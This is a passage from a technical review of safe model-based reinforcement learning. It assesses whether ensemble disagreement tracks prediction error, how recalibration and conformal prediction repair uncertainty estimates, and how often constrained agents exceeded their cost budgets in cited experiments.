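The two studies are therefore compatible. SOOPER's ensemble follows the PETS design of separate networks, which were also the best calibrated in Singh's comparison. The experiments by Wendl and colleagues are good evidence that the spread, with the λ they chose, was large enough for their tasks. But someone with a different robot could not be confident that the same λ would work.

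### When the ranking fails too

Other recent measurements suggest that even the ranking holds only under some conditions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five networks that share a fixed image encoder and predict features of future camera images of a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the starting states and actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.03, no better than guessing, when they came from random behaviour. A follow-up varied the starting states and the actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either became less like the trained policy's.

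Two other model types, each with three separately trained networks, gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 across a mix of familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Vakalis warns that none of these results calibrates the uncertainty. The results also show how much the ranking can vary between models of the same robot. A correlation measured on the old policy's data may therefore be too optimistic for an agent that explores.

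In some models, disagreement can even fall while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used type of model that compresses camera images into a hidden state and predicts how this state changes. They trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next hidden state and measured uncertainty by the networks' disagreement along 50-step rollouts. To measure the real error, they decoded the robot's body position from the hidden state and compared it with the position in a simulator given the same actions.

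On four simulated tasks, the position error grew steadily during the rollouts. Disagreement stayed low throughout rollouts from familiar starting states, while in rollouts from unfamiliar ones it began high, as it should, but soon fell to the same low level. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the model drifting back towards hidden states that were common in training. The networks make similar predictions in those states, even though the robot's actual state is different. When an ensemble predicted physical states directly from an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, but this comparison was only visual and covered a single robot.

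The disagreement in this experiment may have been a fair estimate of the error in each single step. But all five networks made their predictions along a path that another network had produced, so their disagreement could not show that the whole path had diverged from the real one. CAP's penalty for camera images uses the same kind of signal. If its model drifted in the same way, the penalty would be smallest late in the rollout, where the predicted robot is furthest from the real one. Raising κ would then mostly penalise the early steps, where the prediction is still good.

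## Why members can agree and be wrong on unfamiliar states

Even without the drift that Berger and colleagues observed, members can agree on a wrong prediction about an unfamiliar input. They may all extrapolate from the data in the same way, or all lack the information the prediction requires. The planner's search then worsens the problem.

### How similar networks extrapolate

*MOReL* and many other methods build their dynamics models from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. A network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. A straight path leading away from the data crosses only finitely many regions. From some distance onwards, the prediction of member m at distance t is therefore a_m + b_m t, and the spread is

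√(Var(a) + 2t Cov(a, b) + t² Var(b)),

with the variances and covariance taken over the members. Far from the data, the spread grows in proportion to t, at a rate equal to the standard deviation of the slopes b_m. If the members have nearly the same slope, it hardly grows at all. With units that level off for large inputs, such as tanh, the predictions become constant far away, and so does the spread.

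For example, let five networks predict a car's stopping distance directly from its speed, using data from a road with a friction of 0.65 and speeds up to 20 metres per second. The true distance grows with the square of the speed. Beyond the data, each network continues roughly along the straight line it had reached at 20 metres per second. If the slopes of these lines have a standard deviation of 0.1, the result is:

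| Speed | True distance | Average prediction | Error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 31.4 m | 31.4 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 30 m/s | 70.6 m | 62.7 m | 7.8 m | 1.0 m |
| 40 m/s | 125.5 m | 94.1 m | 31.4 m | 2.0 m |

The spread rises with distance from the data, so a filter that rejected any spread above half a metre would keep the car from driving this fast. But the error rises faster than the spread, so β would have to be about 8 at 30 metres per second and 16 at 40 to cover it.

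The reason is that the members share most of their error. Let f be the true mean of an outcome y, σ² the variance of its noise, and μ* the average of the members' predictions. Averaged over members and outcomes, the squared error of a single member is

E[(y − μ_m)²] = σ² + (μ* − f)² + spread².

The middle term is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging. The spread doesn't depend on f, so it contains no information about this term.

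Bias can be large even within the range of the data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, regularisation (the part of training that favours simple functions) kept all the networks from fitting the oscillations, so their predictions were wrong but had little spread. The learned noise level was also too high there, because training attributed the networks' error to noise.

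*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle-physics study, traced a similar bias to networks that were not flexible enough and found that averaging over an ensemble did not remove it. The training procedure does not ensure that members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, and *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that one has to test whether they do.

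*Wrong Together* (2026), a study from a distant field, used several AI models to simulate people's answers to questions and found that 58% of the variance of the error was common to all of them. With that much shared error, averaging even an unlimited number of models would leave 76% of a single model's typical error. Disagreement among the models was higher for an invalid result than for a valid one 87% of the time when the results were differences between estimates, but only 71% of the time when they were the estimates themselves. A likely reason is that shared errors partly cancel in a difference. If dynamics models behave similarly, shared error is a particular problem for constraints. An agent can find the most rewarding plan by comparing plans with one another, but a constraint compares a plan's cost with a fixed budget, so none of the shared error cancels.

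### Information that no member has

If a car's state consists of position and speed, the spread for full braking at 20 metres per second is the same on a wet road as on a dry one, because no member has an input that depends on the water. Likewise, a robot arm that has only moved through empty air has no data on contact forces, and its models may all predict that the hand will pass smoothly through a table. Both are examples of model inadequacy, in which every candidate model lacks something that matters. The spread measures only how much the candidates differ from each other, so it doesn't reveal an error they all share.

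More data may not help if the missing variable is never added to the inputs. Suppose one stop in ten takes place on a wet road with a friction of 0.40, and the others on a dry road with 0.65. Every member learns the average, 0.625, and noise equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.075 in friction. As data accumulate, the spread between the members' predictions shrinks towards zero.

The learned noise is then roughly the right size for a single step, but most of it cancels over the 30 or so steps of a stop, as the differences between members do under TS1. The average friction in a simulated stop has a standard deviation of about 0.014. A stop with friction of 0.40 throughout is 16 standard deviations from the mean, so the planner will almost never simulate one, although one real stop in ten is like this.

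Adding wetness to the state fixes this fault, but the ensemble still needs wet data. Young (2026) proves an extreme version of this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training data come from one region, where outcomes are fair coin flips. The outcome in a second region depends on a hidden bit, and the coin flips carry no information about it. Unlimited data from the first region leave the uncertainty about the second unchanged, but one noiseless observation from the second region removes it. The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data would reduce, therefore has to specify where the data come from.

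Rare conditions are nearly as hard to learn about as absent ones. If one transition in 10,000 comes from a wet road and the transitions are independent, a dataset of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing no wet-road transitions.

Young also finds that what an ensemble's spread measures in such a region depends on how the networks were trained. When networks fit the data exactly, the spread away from the data comes from their initial weights, as in the linear model with more parameters than data. In Young's experiments, the formula for this case matched the measured variance with a median relative error of 1.9%. When training instead led all networks to the same average prediction, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed constant.

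### How the search finds underestimated costs

Even if the members' errors were unbiased and the spread had the right scale on average, both properties could fail for the plan that the planner chooses. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans with the same real cost and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. If the model's prediction errors are independent and standard normal, the model underestimates the chosen plan's cost by 3.2 standard deviations on average.

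| Plans compared | Average underestimate for the chosen plan | Chance that β = 2 covers it | β needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 79% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | about 0% | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | about 0% | 4.4 |

A margin of two standard deviations would cover the real cost of about 98% of the 1,000 plans, but it would almost never cover the real cost of the plan the agent carries out, because the agent chooses the plan with the most favourable prediction. Good coverage on familiar data therefore overstates coverage in the states the agent visits.

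The example exaggerates the effect in two ways. First, similar plans have similar errors. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.9, the average underestimate falls from 3.2 to 1.0. Second, real plans differ in cost, so a low prediction is partly justified. If the real costs vary as much as the errors do, the average underestimate falls from 3.2 to 2.3.

A correct posterior would avoid the problem. Its probabilities already account for all the data, so they hold for every plan, including the one the planner picks. In the example, if the posterior included the fact that the plans are equally good, differences between the predictions for them would not affect the planner's choice. This is a strong reason to care whether an ensemble is close to a posterior, and not only whether it predicts well.

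A planner that maximises reward within a cost budget also selects for errors. Suppose the 1,000 most rewarding plans all exceed the budget by two standard deviations of the model's error. Without an allowance for error, about 23 of them will appear to be within budget, and the planner will choose one of these. With β = 2, the chance that at least one plan passes is 3% if the spread is correct, but 74% if the spread is half as large as it should be.

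The search also favours plans whose spread is underestimated. If the planner minimises the pessimistic cost with β = 2 over 1,000 equally good plans, and the spread is ten times too small for 10 of them, the planner will choose one of those 10 more than half the time.

*MOReL* trained policies in a learned model with and without its check for unknown states. The policies trained without the check did fairly well at first, about as well as some earlier model-free methods. On three of the four simulated robots, however, their real performance could deteriorate after a few hundred updates, while the policies trained with it improved almost steadily. Training without the check had probably begun to exploit the model's errors. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that rank correlation dropped on half-cheetah once a policy had exploited the model.

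### When disagreement does detect the unfamiliar

An early study of this question, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), ran a large benchmark of how accuracy and calibration change when test data shift away from the training data. The benchmark covered classification, where a wrong answer does not affect the next input, whereas in control an error can lead the agent to even less familiar inputs.

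*MOReL* brought the idea to planning in 2020. Its theory counts a state-action pair as known only if the model's total variation distance from the truth is guaranteed to be small. In practice, MOReL replaces this guarantee with a tuned threshold on the disagreement among four networks. On 20 datasets of a million steps each, it earned the highest reward on 12, while the next best method led on 5. The return in the pessimistic model also never substantially exceeded the return in the real simulator, which is consistent with disagreement catching the harmful errors.

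*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a performance guarantee for a variant of MOReL that measures the largest disagreement between any two models consistent with the data. If the data come only from dry roads, these models include one in which friction drops to 0.40 in the rain. In practice, an ensemble of four trained networks includes only four of the consistent models, and training may produce none that resembles the one with low friction in the rain.

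### Do penalties work for the stated reason?

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether penalties for model uncertainty succeed because they guard against model errors. They replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which makes the uncertainty penalty zero, and changed nothing else. The score of a leading penalty method fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets, although one would expect it to improve. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, it fell from 113 to 6 on one hopper dataset and from 115 to 8 on one for a two-legged walker. Half-cheetah was much less affected.

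These methods learn the value of a state, meaning the reward still to come from it. They simulate short rollouts from recorded states and update each state's value using the estimated value of the next one. Some states lie so far from the data that a rollout can reach them only on its last step. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. Their values are used to update other states, but no update ever corrects them. If one of these values is too high, the policy steers towards that state and the error spreads to the values of other states.

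Sims and colleagues confirmed this in a simple two-dimensional task, with rollouts of 10 steps and episodes of 30. The agent ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Such states made up 0.4% of the states in training, and correcting their values solved the problem. Their method trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate, so it needs no estimate of model uncertainty. It worked with both the learned and the true dynamics.

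Ensemble penalties helped on these tasks because dynamics models also tend to disagree far from the data, where the edge-of-reach states are. High reward with a penalty is therefore weak evidence that disagreement detects errors in the dynamics. Sims and colleagues add that the models on these benchmarks are already very accurate, so model errors may matter more on a harder system. They extend their conclusion to all methods of this type, including MOReL, but this is less certain because their explanation depends on value updates from truncated rollouts, and MOReL trains its policy with a different algorithm.

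The same gap can arise for costs. If a cost critic learns from one-second rollouts, some states just before a crash may appear only at the end of a rollout. The critic's cost estimate for those states could be close to zero, and nothing in training would correct it. A penalty on disagreement may hide this error while the model is poor, but the error may reappear as the model improves and the penalty shrinks.

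### A safety filter for hazards missing from the data

Experiments that measure failures directly provide better evidence. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, studied camera-based models with a hidden state, like those of Berger and colleagues. In one illustration, the training images never showed a simulated car entering a rectangular hazard. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into the hazard, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe place outside it. A planner using this model would treat driving into the hazard as safe.

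To address this, they use a filter that takes over from the task policy when continuing would lead to a failure. It counts a transition as a failure if the model predicts harm or if the members of an ensemble (five or ten, depending on the task) disagree too much about the next hidden state. Because the ensemble evaluates the transition, it can detect the jump itself. A detector that used only the predicted hidden state was much less accurate, since the state after the jump looks familiar.

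In a test with a simulated car, none of the 1,000 training trajectories entered the forbidden area. The car stayed safe in 97% of runs when its only warning was the ensemble's disagreement, measured by comparing the members' whole Gaussians. It stayed safe in 94% when the measure was the variance of the members' means, but in only 79% when it was the largest learned noise, which is essentially the penalty that MOPO and CAP use for state vectors.

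Two more tasks used a robot arm. In simulation, it had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. A harder version changed the blocks' size, weight and friction. On a real robot, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse, this time with a filter on. The table shows how often the runs failed.

| Test | No filter | Filter without ensemble | Filter with ensemble |
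|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Simulated blocks, changed properties | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Replayed Jenga collapses | 100% | 82% | 8% |

This is good evidence that disagreement often rises in new situations and that an agent can act on it in time. The ensemble helped most where the data were poorest. In another test with the simulated car, the filters with and without the ensemble classified states equally well once the data included 1,000 random trajectories, some of which entered the hazard. With no random trajectories, the filter without the ensemble did no better than guessing.

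Disagreement can still miss failures. With changed blocks, more than one run in five failed, and under a second task policy almost one in three did. The test changed visible and invisible properties together, so it can't show whether the ensemble reacted to the new friction or only to the new size. Caution also left the task unfinished in 14% of runs in the harder version, compared with none without the ensemble.

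The failure rate also depends on how the agent uses the disagreement. Seo and colleagues trained a policy without their filter, penalizing disagreement in its reward instead. It failed in 63% of runs with the original blocks and 95% with the changed ones. Adding the filter reduced the failures to 26% and 36%. They tried only one penalty weight, so a larger one might have done better.

The disagreement threshold comes from held-out trajectories that resemble the training data. This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't limit how many unfamiliar transitions stay below the threshold. Seo and colleagues state that they can't guarantee zero failures. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and encounters no unknown disturbance, such as a sudden change in friction.

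### When correction comes too late

Unlike an agent with fixed data, an agent that keeps learning can correct its model. If its plans rely on a wrong prediction, it will soon visit the states concerned and record what happens there. Planning finds the model's most favourable errors, and following the plans collects the data that correct them. Eisele and colleagues use a similar cycle to enlarge the region they treat as certain, but states where the members agree on a wrong prediction are in that region from the start.

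The cycle works well when mistakes do little harm. If a walking robot can stumble a hundred times without damage, its model will learn about slippery floors. But when a single violation is serious, the model has to be corrected before the harm occurs. Suppose the car that allows for a friction as low as 0.64 starts braking 31.9 metres before an obstacle, on a road that is wet for the first time and has a friction of 0.40. After a tenth of a second, the car has slowed by 0.39 metres per second instead of the expected 0.69. The difference is ten times the ensemble's spread, so the agent could recognise at once that its model is wrong. By then, however, the car needs 49 metres to stop and has 30, so it hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second, or 44 kilometres per hour.

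Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, call a state irrecoverable if it is still safe but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to harm. To foresee these states without entering them, they rely on a calibrated model, which they explicitly say has to extrapolate. The method needs the model's error bounds to be right exactly where the agent can't safely check them.

Seo and colleagues propose halting when even the backup action is too uncertain. That suits a robot arm next to a Jenga tower, but it does not help a car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

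Braking briefly 100 metres before the obstacle would have revealed the low friction at almost no risk. But methods such as ActSafe and the one Kim and colleagues used for their vehicle explore where the members disagree, and the members agreed about this road, so someone who knows that roads get wet would have to add the brake test by hand.

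## Recalibration and conformal prediction as repairs

Recalibration and conformal prediction can often use held-out data to correct the scale of an ensemble's spread without retraining the networks. Recalibration adjusts the model's predicted probabilities until they match the frequencies in those data. Conformal prediction uses the held-out errors to set the width of an interval, and comes with a theorem about how often the interval will contain the true value.

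### Mapping stated to observed probabilities

For a stop that ends at distance y, let F(y) be the probability the model gave to stopping within that distance. If the model is calibrated, F(y) is below 0.90 in 90% of stops. Suppose it is below 0.90 in only 75% of held-out stops. Recalibration fits a function R that maps each probability p to the fraction of held-out stops with F(y) below p, so R(0.90) = 0.75. It then replaces F with R(F). If R(0.99) = 0.90, then 90% of stops end within the distance the model gave as its 99% point.

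Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added this step to the training loop. After each trial, the agent splits its data into a training set and a calibration set, retrains the model on the first and fits R on the second. On each of three simulated control tasks, a recalibrated PETS ensemble did at least as well as the original, and on half-cheetah it needed about half as many samples.

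They also tested recalibration on ordering perishable goods for a supermarket chain, with a single network in place of the ensemble. The sum of wasted and missing items fell from 20,506 to 16,793 units. Shortages fell from 17,358 to 9,327, but waste rose from 3,148 to 7,466. The reward counted both equally, so it improved. If waste had been a separate cost with its own budget, the same change in orders would have more than doubled that cost.

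None of these experiments had a safety constraint, so they did not measure safety. Malik and colleagues discuss safety in one paragraph, arguing that an agent relying on a miscalibrated 90% interval for the next state is more likely to enter a failure state. They also prove that in a finite environment a calibrated model gives the correct value of a policy, averaged over the states the policy visits in the long run. For a constraint, the model would have to be calibrated on the states the next policy will visit, which the agent has not yet recorded.

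### Fitting a single multiplier

A simpler repair multiplies every standard deviation by the same number. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) do this in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that must keep earning reward while an adversary disturbs it. After each episode, they set aside 10% of the data. Once the five-member ensemble is trained, they use a binary search between 0.01 and 100 to find the multiplier with the smallest calibration error, which measures the gap between stated and observed frequencies.

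Curi and colleagues' theory assumes the calibration that safety proofs need, which is much stricter than average coverage on held-out data can establish. In their main experiments they set β to 1, and one standard deviation covers only 68% of Gaussian errors even with perfect calibration. The held-out 10% is also not fully independent of training, because it determines when training stops.

A multiplier fitted to the total standard deviation can leave the model's spread much too small. Suppose the car's model has a spread of 3 centimetres, but its real error has a standard deviation of 9 centimetres. The model has also learned a noise standard deviation of 15 centimetres, which is correct. The total standard deviation is then 15.3 centimetres when it should be 17.5, and a multiplier of 1.14 fixes it. The same multiplier raises the spread to only 3.4 centimetres, when it should be 9. Calibrating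 the spread itself requires separating model error from noise, for example by averaging many stops made under the same conditions.

### A multiplier for each horizon

No single multiplier can correct the walking robot's model, because the required factor grows from 6.6 at one step to 42 over 368 steps. Singh therefore fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon on nine of the ten released episodes and tested it on the tenth, holding out each episode in turn.

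This repaired the middle of the distribution. Coverage at one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon. At two standard deviations, however, coverage over 100 steps was 84% instead of 95%, so more than three times as many values as expected fell outside the interval. The errors were heavy-tailed, with large ones more common than in a Gaussian distribution with the same middle.

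The released model may have been trained on these same episodes. For models that Singh trained and tested on unseen episodes, the multipliers brought coverage close enough to the target in only 72 of 180 tests. Coverage at 100 steps averaged 67% across the tests, almost exactly the target. The multipliers were evidently too large for some episodes and too small for others.

A safety constraint depends mostly on the tail of the error distribution, and this repair leaves the tail wrong. Suppose the car's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres on nine stops out of ten and 60 centimetres on the tenth. A Gaussian rescaled to contain the right 68% of errors has a standard deviation of 11.3 centimetres. Using this Gaussian, the planner would add a margin of 26 centimetres to keep the chance of overrunning at 1%, but 3.7% of stops would overrun that margin. Keeping the chance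 at 1% would require a margin of 77 centimetres.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids the Gaussian assumption by taking the margin directly from the ranked errors. It can treat a whole episode as one case, so nobody has to assume anything about how errors at different steps depend on each other. The split version works as follows:

1. Train the ensemble on some episodes and hold out N others.
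2. Give each held-out episode a score, such as the largest ratio of error to spread at any step and in any coordinate.
3. Choose α, the acceptable probability of a miss, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score in position k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
5. In a new episode, use q as the confidence multiplier, so that each interval extends q times the spread on either side of the prediction.

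With 19 held-out episodes and α = 10%, k is 18. If the 18th smallest ratio is 7.2, the planner sets β to 7.2.

The proof assumes that the 20 episodes, 19 old and one new, are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent episodes from the same policy and environment are exchangeable. The new episode's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it is among the lowest 18 with probability 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. In general, the whole new episode stays inside its intervals with probability at least 1 − α and, without ties, less than 1 − α + 1/(N + 1).

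If k is larger than N, no finite interval qualifies. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 episodes, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. The same minimums apply to the number of ensemble members drawn from a correct posterior, because both results follow from ranking. The ten episodes in Singh's study would be enough for a 90% guarantee but not for a 95% one.

The theorem guarantees valid intervals even if the spread is inaccurate, but an uninformative spread makes them wider than necessary. One can also score the raw error without the spread. This covers errors shared by all members as long as they occur in the held-out episodes, but it makes the margin equally wide in familiar and unfamiliar states.

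For a safety constraint, the most direct score is the amount by which an episode's real cost exceeds the predicted cost. Adding q to the prediction gives a pessimistic estimate, which the real cost exceeds with probability at most α. This bound suits a chance constraint but does not by itself satisfy a budget on expected cost. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) similarly measures the gap between predicted and true trajectories and tightens the planner's constraint to allow for it.

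The guarantee averages over new episodes, so the intervals may fail in every wet-road episode and still reach 90% coverage overall if such episodes are rare. It also averages over the held-out sets that could have been drawn. With 19 held-out episodes and α = 10%, about 8% of such sets give intervals whose true coverage is below 80%.

### When the interval changes the policy

A planner that uses the interval to choose its next policy can break exchangeability. For example, the five networks that predict stopping distance from speed have data only up to 20 metres per second. The car first sees an obstacle from 45 metres away, and a cautious margin of 13.6 metres has so far kept it at 20 metres per second. The largest error in 19 held-out stops at this speed is 0.5 metres, so conformal prediction gives a margin of 0.5 metres at the 95% level.

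With the smaller margin, the planner accepts a speed of 24.2 metres per second, at which the model predicts a stopping distance of 44.5 metres. The car actually needs 45.9 metres, so it hits the obstacle at about 12 kilometres per hour. The interval was valid for stops from 20 metres per second, but using it led the planner to choose a different speed.

Recalibrating on stops at the new speed gives a margin of 1.4 metres. The car slows to 23.9 metres per second and stops with 20 centimetres to spare. The error at this speed is only 1.2 metres, so the next recalibration gives a smaller margin and the car touches the obstacle again. The margins settle near 1.2 metres, but every other policy along the way is unsafe. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes the same limitation in an earlier method that recalibrates repeatedly. That method's results converge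 under certain conditions, but it does not guarantee coverage after each update.

If the total variation distance between the episode distributions of the old and new policies is ε, coverage can fall by as much as ε. For nearly deterministic robots, even a small policy change can bring this distance close to 1. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) therefore treats a threshold calibrated under one policy as valid only for that policy. A 95% guarantee needs 19 episodes from the same policy, but the agent in the race car experiment updated its policy after every episode, so each policy produced only one.

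One advantage of calibrating on the planner's own episodes, rather than on randomly chosen test transitions, is that the episodes reflect the planner's tendency to choose plans whose cost the model underestimates.

### Allowing for the change of policy

One remedy is to weight each held-out episode by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. If both policies choose actions at random with known probabilities, the unknown dynamics cancel and the ratio depends only on those probabilities. But the ratio can become so large that a few episodes outweigh all the others. For example, if the new policy is 10% more likely to choose the recorded action at each of 100 steps, the ratio is about 14,000. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies the difficulty of evaluating such quantities, especially in high-dimensional spaces, as the main obstacle to using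 conformal methods when the distribution shifts. Reweighting also cannot account for actions that the new policy takes but the old one never took.

Another remedy is to add a margin for the effect of changing the policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a car among pedestrians who react to how it drives. The car starts with a safety radius around each pedestrian's predicted path that is known to be large enough. It runs its policy several times, calibrates the radius on those runs, and adds the largest effect that the planned policy change could have on the pedestrians. This effect is at most a sensitivity constant times the largest change in any control input. Calculating this bound requires known Lipschitz constants for the motions of the car and the pedestrians.

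The same idea would have prevented the collision at 24.2 metres per second. Suppose an engineer knows that the model's error grows by at most 0.8 metres for each additional metre per second. The planner then has to allow 0.5 metres plus 0.8 times the increase in speed. It chooses 23.3 metres per second, and the car stops with 2.3 metres to spare.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also strengthen the guarantee by replacing α with α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), so that with probability at least 1 − δ it holds for the particular runs used in calibration. For α = 10% and δ = 5%, this takes at least 150 runs of each policy. The formula is conservative, since using the largest score would require only 29 runs, but even 29 is a lot for a physical robot that improves its policy after every episode.

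### Adapting the interval during a run

Adaptive conformal prediction drops exchangeability and relies on feedback. At each step the agent compares its last prediction with what happened and sets

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t),

where λ is a step size and miss_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The next interval uses the 1 − α_{t+1} quantile of the errors so far. A miss therefore widens the interval, and a hit narrows it slightly. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, state the guarantee, which holds for any sequence of data. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

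(max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ).

With α = 20% and λ = 0.05, the share of misses over T steps can exceed α by at most 17/T. The limit is therefore 21.7% over 1,000 steps, but 37% over 100 steps.

The guarantee doesn't limit *which* steps are misses. On a dry road, the rule narrows the interval until about one prediction in five falls outside it. The car therefore reaches ice with a small margin, which widens only after the first misses. CAP's rule for κ has the same weakness, but it updates only after a whole episode's cost is known, whereas this rule responds to prediction errors that may occur before any harm.

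Two papers claim more for the method than it provides. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) and *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use fast approximations of Gaussian processes instead of ensembles. Their safety condition limits how quickly the robot may approach danger. For example, a robot 10 metres from a wall might have to be at least 9 metres away after the next step. Both papers sensibly score the error in this condition directly, so errors irrelevant to safety don't widen the margin. If the calibrated error is 0.3 metres, the predicted distance must be at least 9.3 metres.

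Both papers claim that the condition then holds with probability 1 − α at each step. Their proofs take this probability from ordinary conformal prediction, which requires exchangeable data. Data from a learning robot are not exchangeable, so the papers use the adaptive version, which guarantees only long-run average coverage.

### Failure rates with conformal thresholds

In robot experiments, Seo and colleagues used a conformal method to set the ensemble disagreement threshold for their filter, which reduced failures in the simulated block task from 41% to 20%. For each held-out trajectory, they found the disagreement level that most transitions stayed below, then set the threshold at a high quantile of these levels across trajectories.

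The filter's accuracy depended on the threshold. In the test with the simulated car and an unseen hazard, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. With the threshold raised by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of unsafe states. With the threshold lowered by 0.3, it recognised 96% of unsafe states but only 85% of safe ones. In the block task, measuring disagreement by the variance of the members' means gave slightly fewer failures (18%) but left the task unfinished in 28% of runs, compared with 8% for the measure that Seo and colleagues preferred. A calibrated threshold therefore doesn't make up for a less suitable measure of uncertainty.

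Cao and Bansal tested a case in which the ensemble members agree but are wrong. They trained a model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The members disagreed no more inside the zone than outside, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the difference between the hidden state the model predicted and the one it infers from the next camera image. This error rose sharply as the car entered the zone. The filter widened its interval, evaluated safety at the worst state inside it, and steered the car away in time.

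Cao and Bansal compared the two filters again on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the model's natural errors, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures of all the methods tested. When they delayed the camera images or changed the model's time step, the ensemble filter had the fewest failures, but it often stalled the arm, and the adaptive filter completed the task more often. On a real arm, they replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato into a bin. With delayed images, the adaptive filter rescued twice as many of the failing attempts as the best alternative.

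These results are good evidence that observed errors can reveal faults that disagreement misses. The formal guarantee is much weaker. Cao and Bansal cap the interval's width so that the filter doesn't consider meaningless states. With the settings for the simulated arm, their theorem allows up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run to fall outside the interval, and this limit holds with 95% probability. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration set, which the filter's own interventions can violate. Cao and Bansal state that the method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

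### What each repair needs

| Repair | What it needs | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier | Held-out transitions | Errors that outgrow the spread over a rollout, and heavy tails |
| A multiplier for each horizon | Held-out rollouts | Heavy tails, and differences between episodes |
| Split conformal prediction | Exchangeable held-out episodes | Changes of policy, and rare conditions |
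| Reweighted episodes | Probability ratios between the policies | Behaviour the old policy never tried |
| Margin for the change of policy | New runs of each policy, a sensitivity bound and a safe start | Errors in the sensitivity bound |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | The prediction error after every step | The first misses after a change |
| CAP's rule for κ | The real cost after every episode | The first violations |

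A practical combination is to calibrate on whole episodes while the policy stays fixed, add a margin whenever the policy changes, and monitor prediction errors during each run. On the first wet road, however, the held-out episodes and the margin would both reflect dry conditions. Monitoring would reveal the error only once the car was braking, which was too late to stop in the earlier example.

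## Constraint violations recorded in experiments

The most direct test of a safe agent is to train it and count how often it exceeds its cost budget. Researchers have tested CAP, SOOPER, SBSRL and Dyna-SAuR this way, and these agents mostly had far fewer violations than agents that ignore model error. But an agent can also stay within budget because it started from a cautious policy or has not yet learned to do anything dangerous.

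### CAP on a grid, a running robot and a race track

Ma and colleagues first tested CAP on 100 randomly generated grids, where each of the agent's moves had a 20% chance of slipping in a random direction. The budget was 0.1. On each grid, the agent computed 30 policies in sequence and collected 500 transitions with each. They report that none of the 3,000 policies exceeded the budget. Without the penalty, an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies per grid exceeded it, and the return was only about 1% higher.

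This result supports cost penalties but not ensembles, because the penalty on the grid comes from visit counts. The violation count may also leave out the first policy on each grid. Ma and colleagues observe that its average return is higher than the best safe policy's, and explain that CAP's first policy can violate the constraint.

The experiments on two harder tasks used an ensemble of five networks. On half-cheetah, the cost is the robot's speed, and the budget of 152 is half the cost incurred by an expert runner trained without a constraint. On Car-Racing, the agent drives around random tracks and sees only images from above. Each step in which a wheel skids adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is zero. The table shows the average number of training episodes that exceeded the budget and the reward the agent earned at the end, with κ either fixed or adjusted after every episode.

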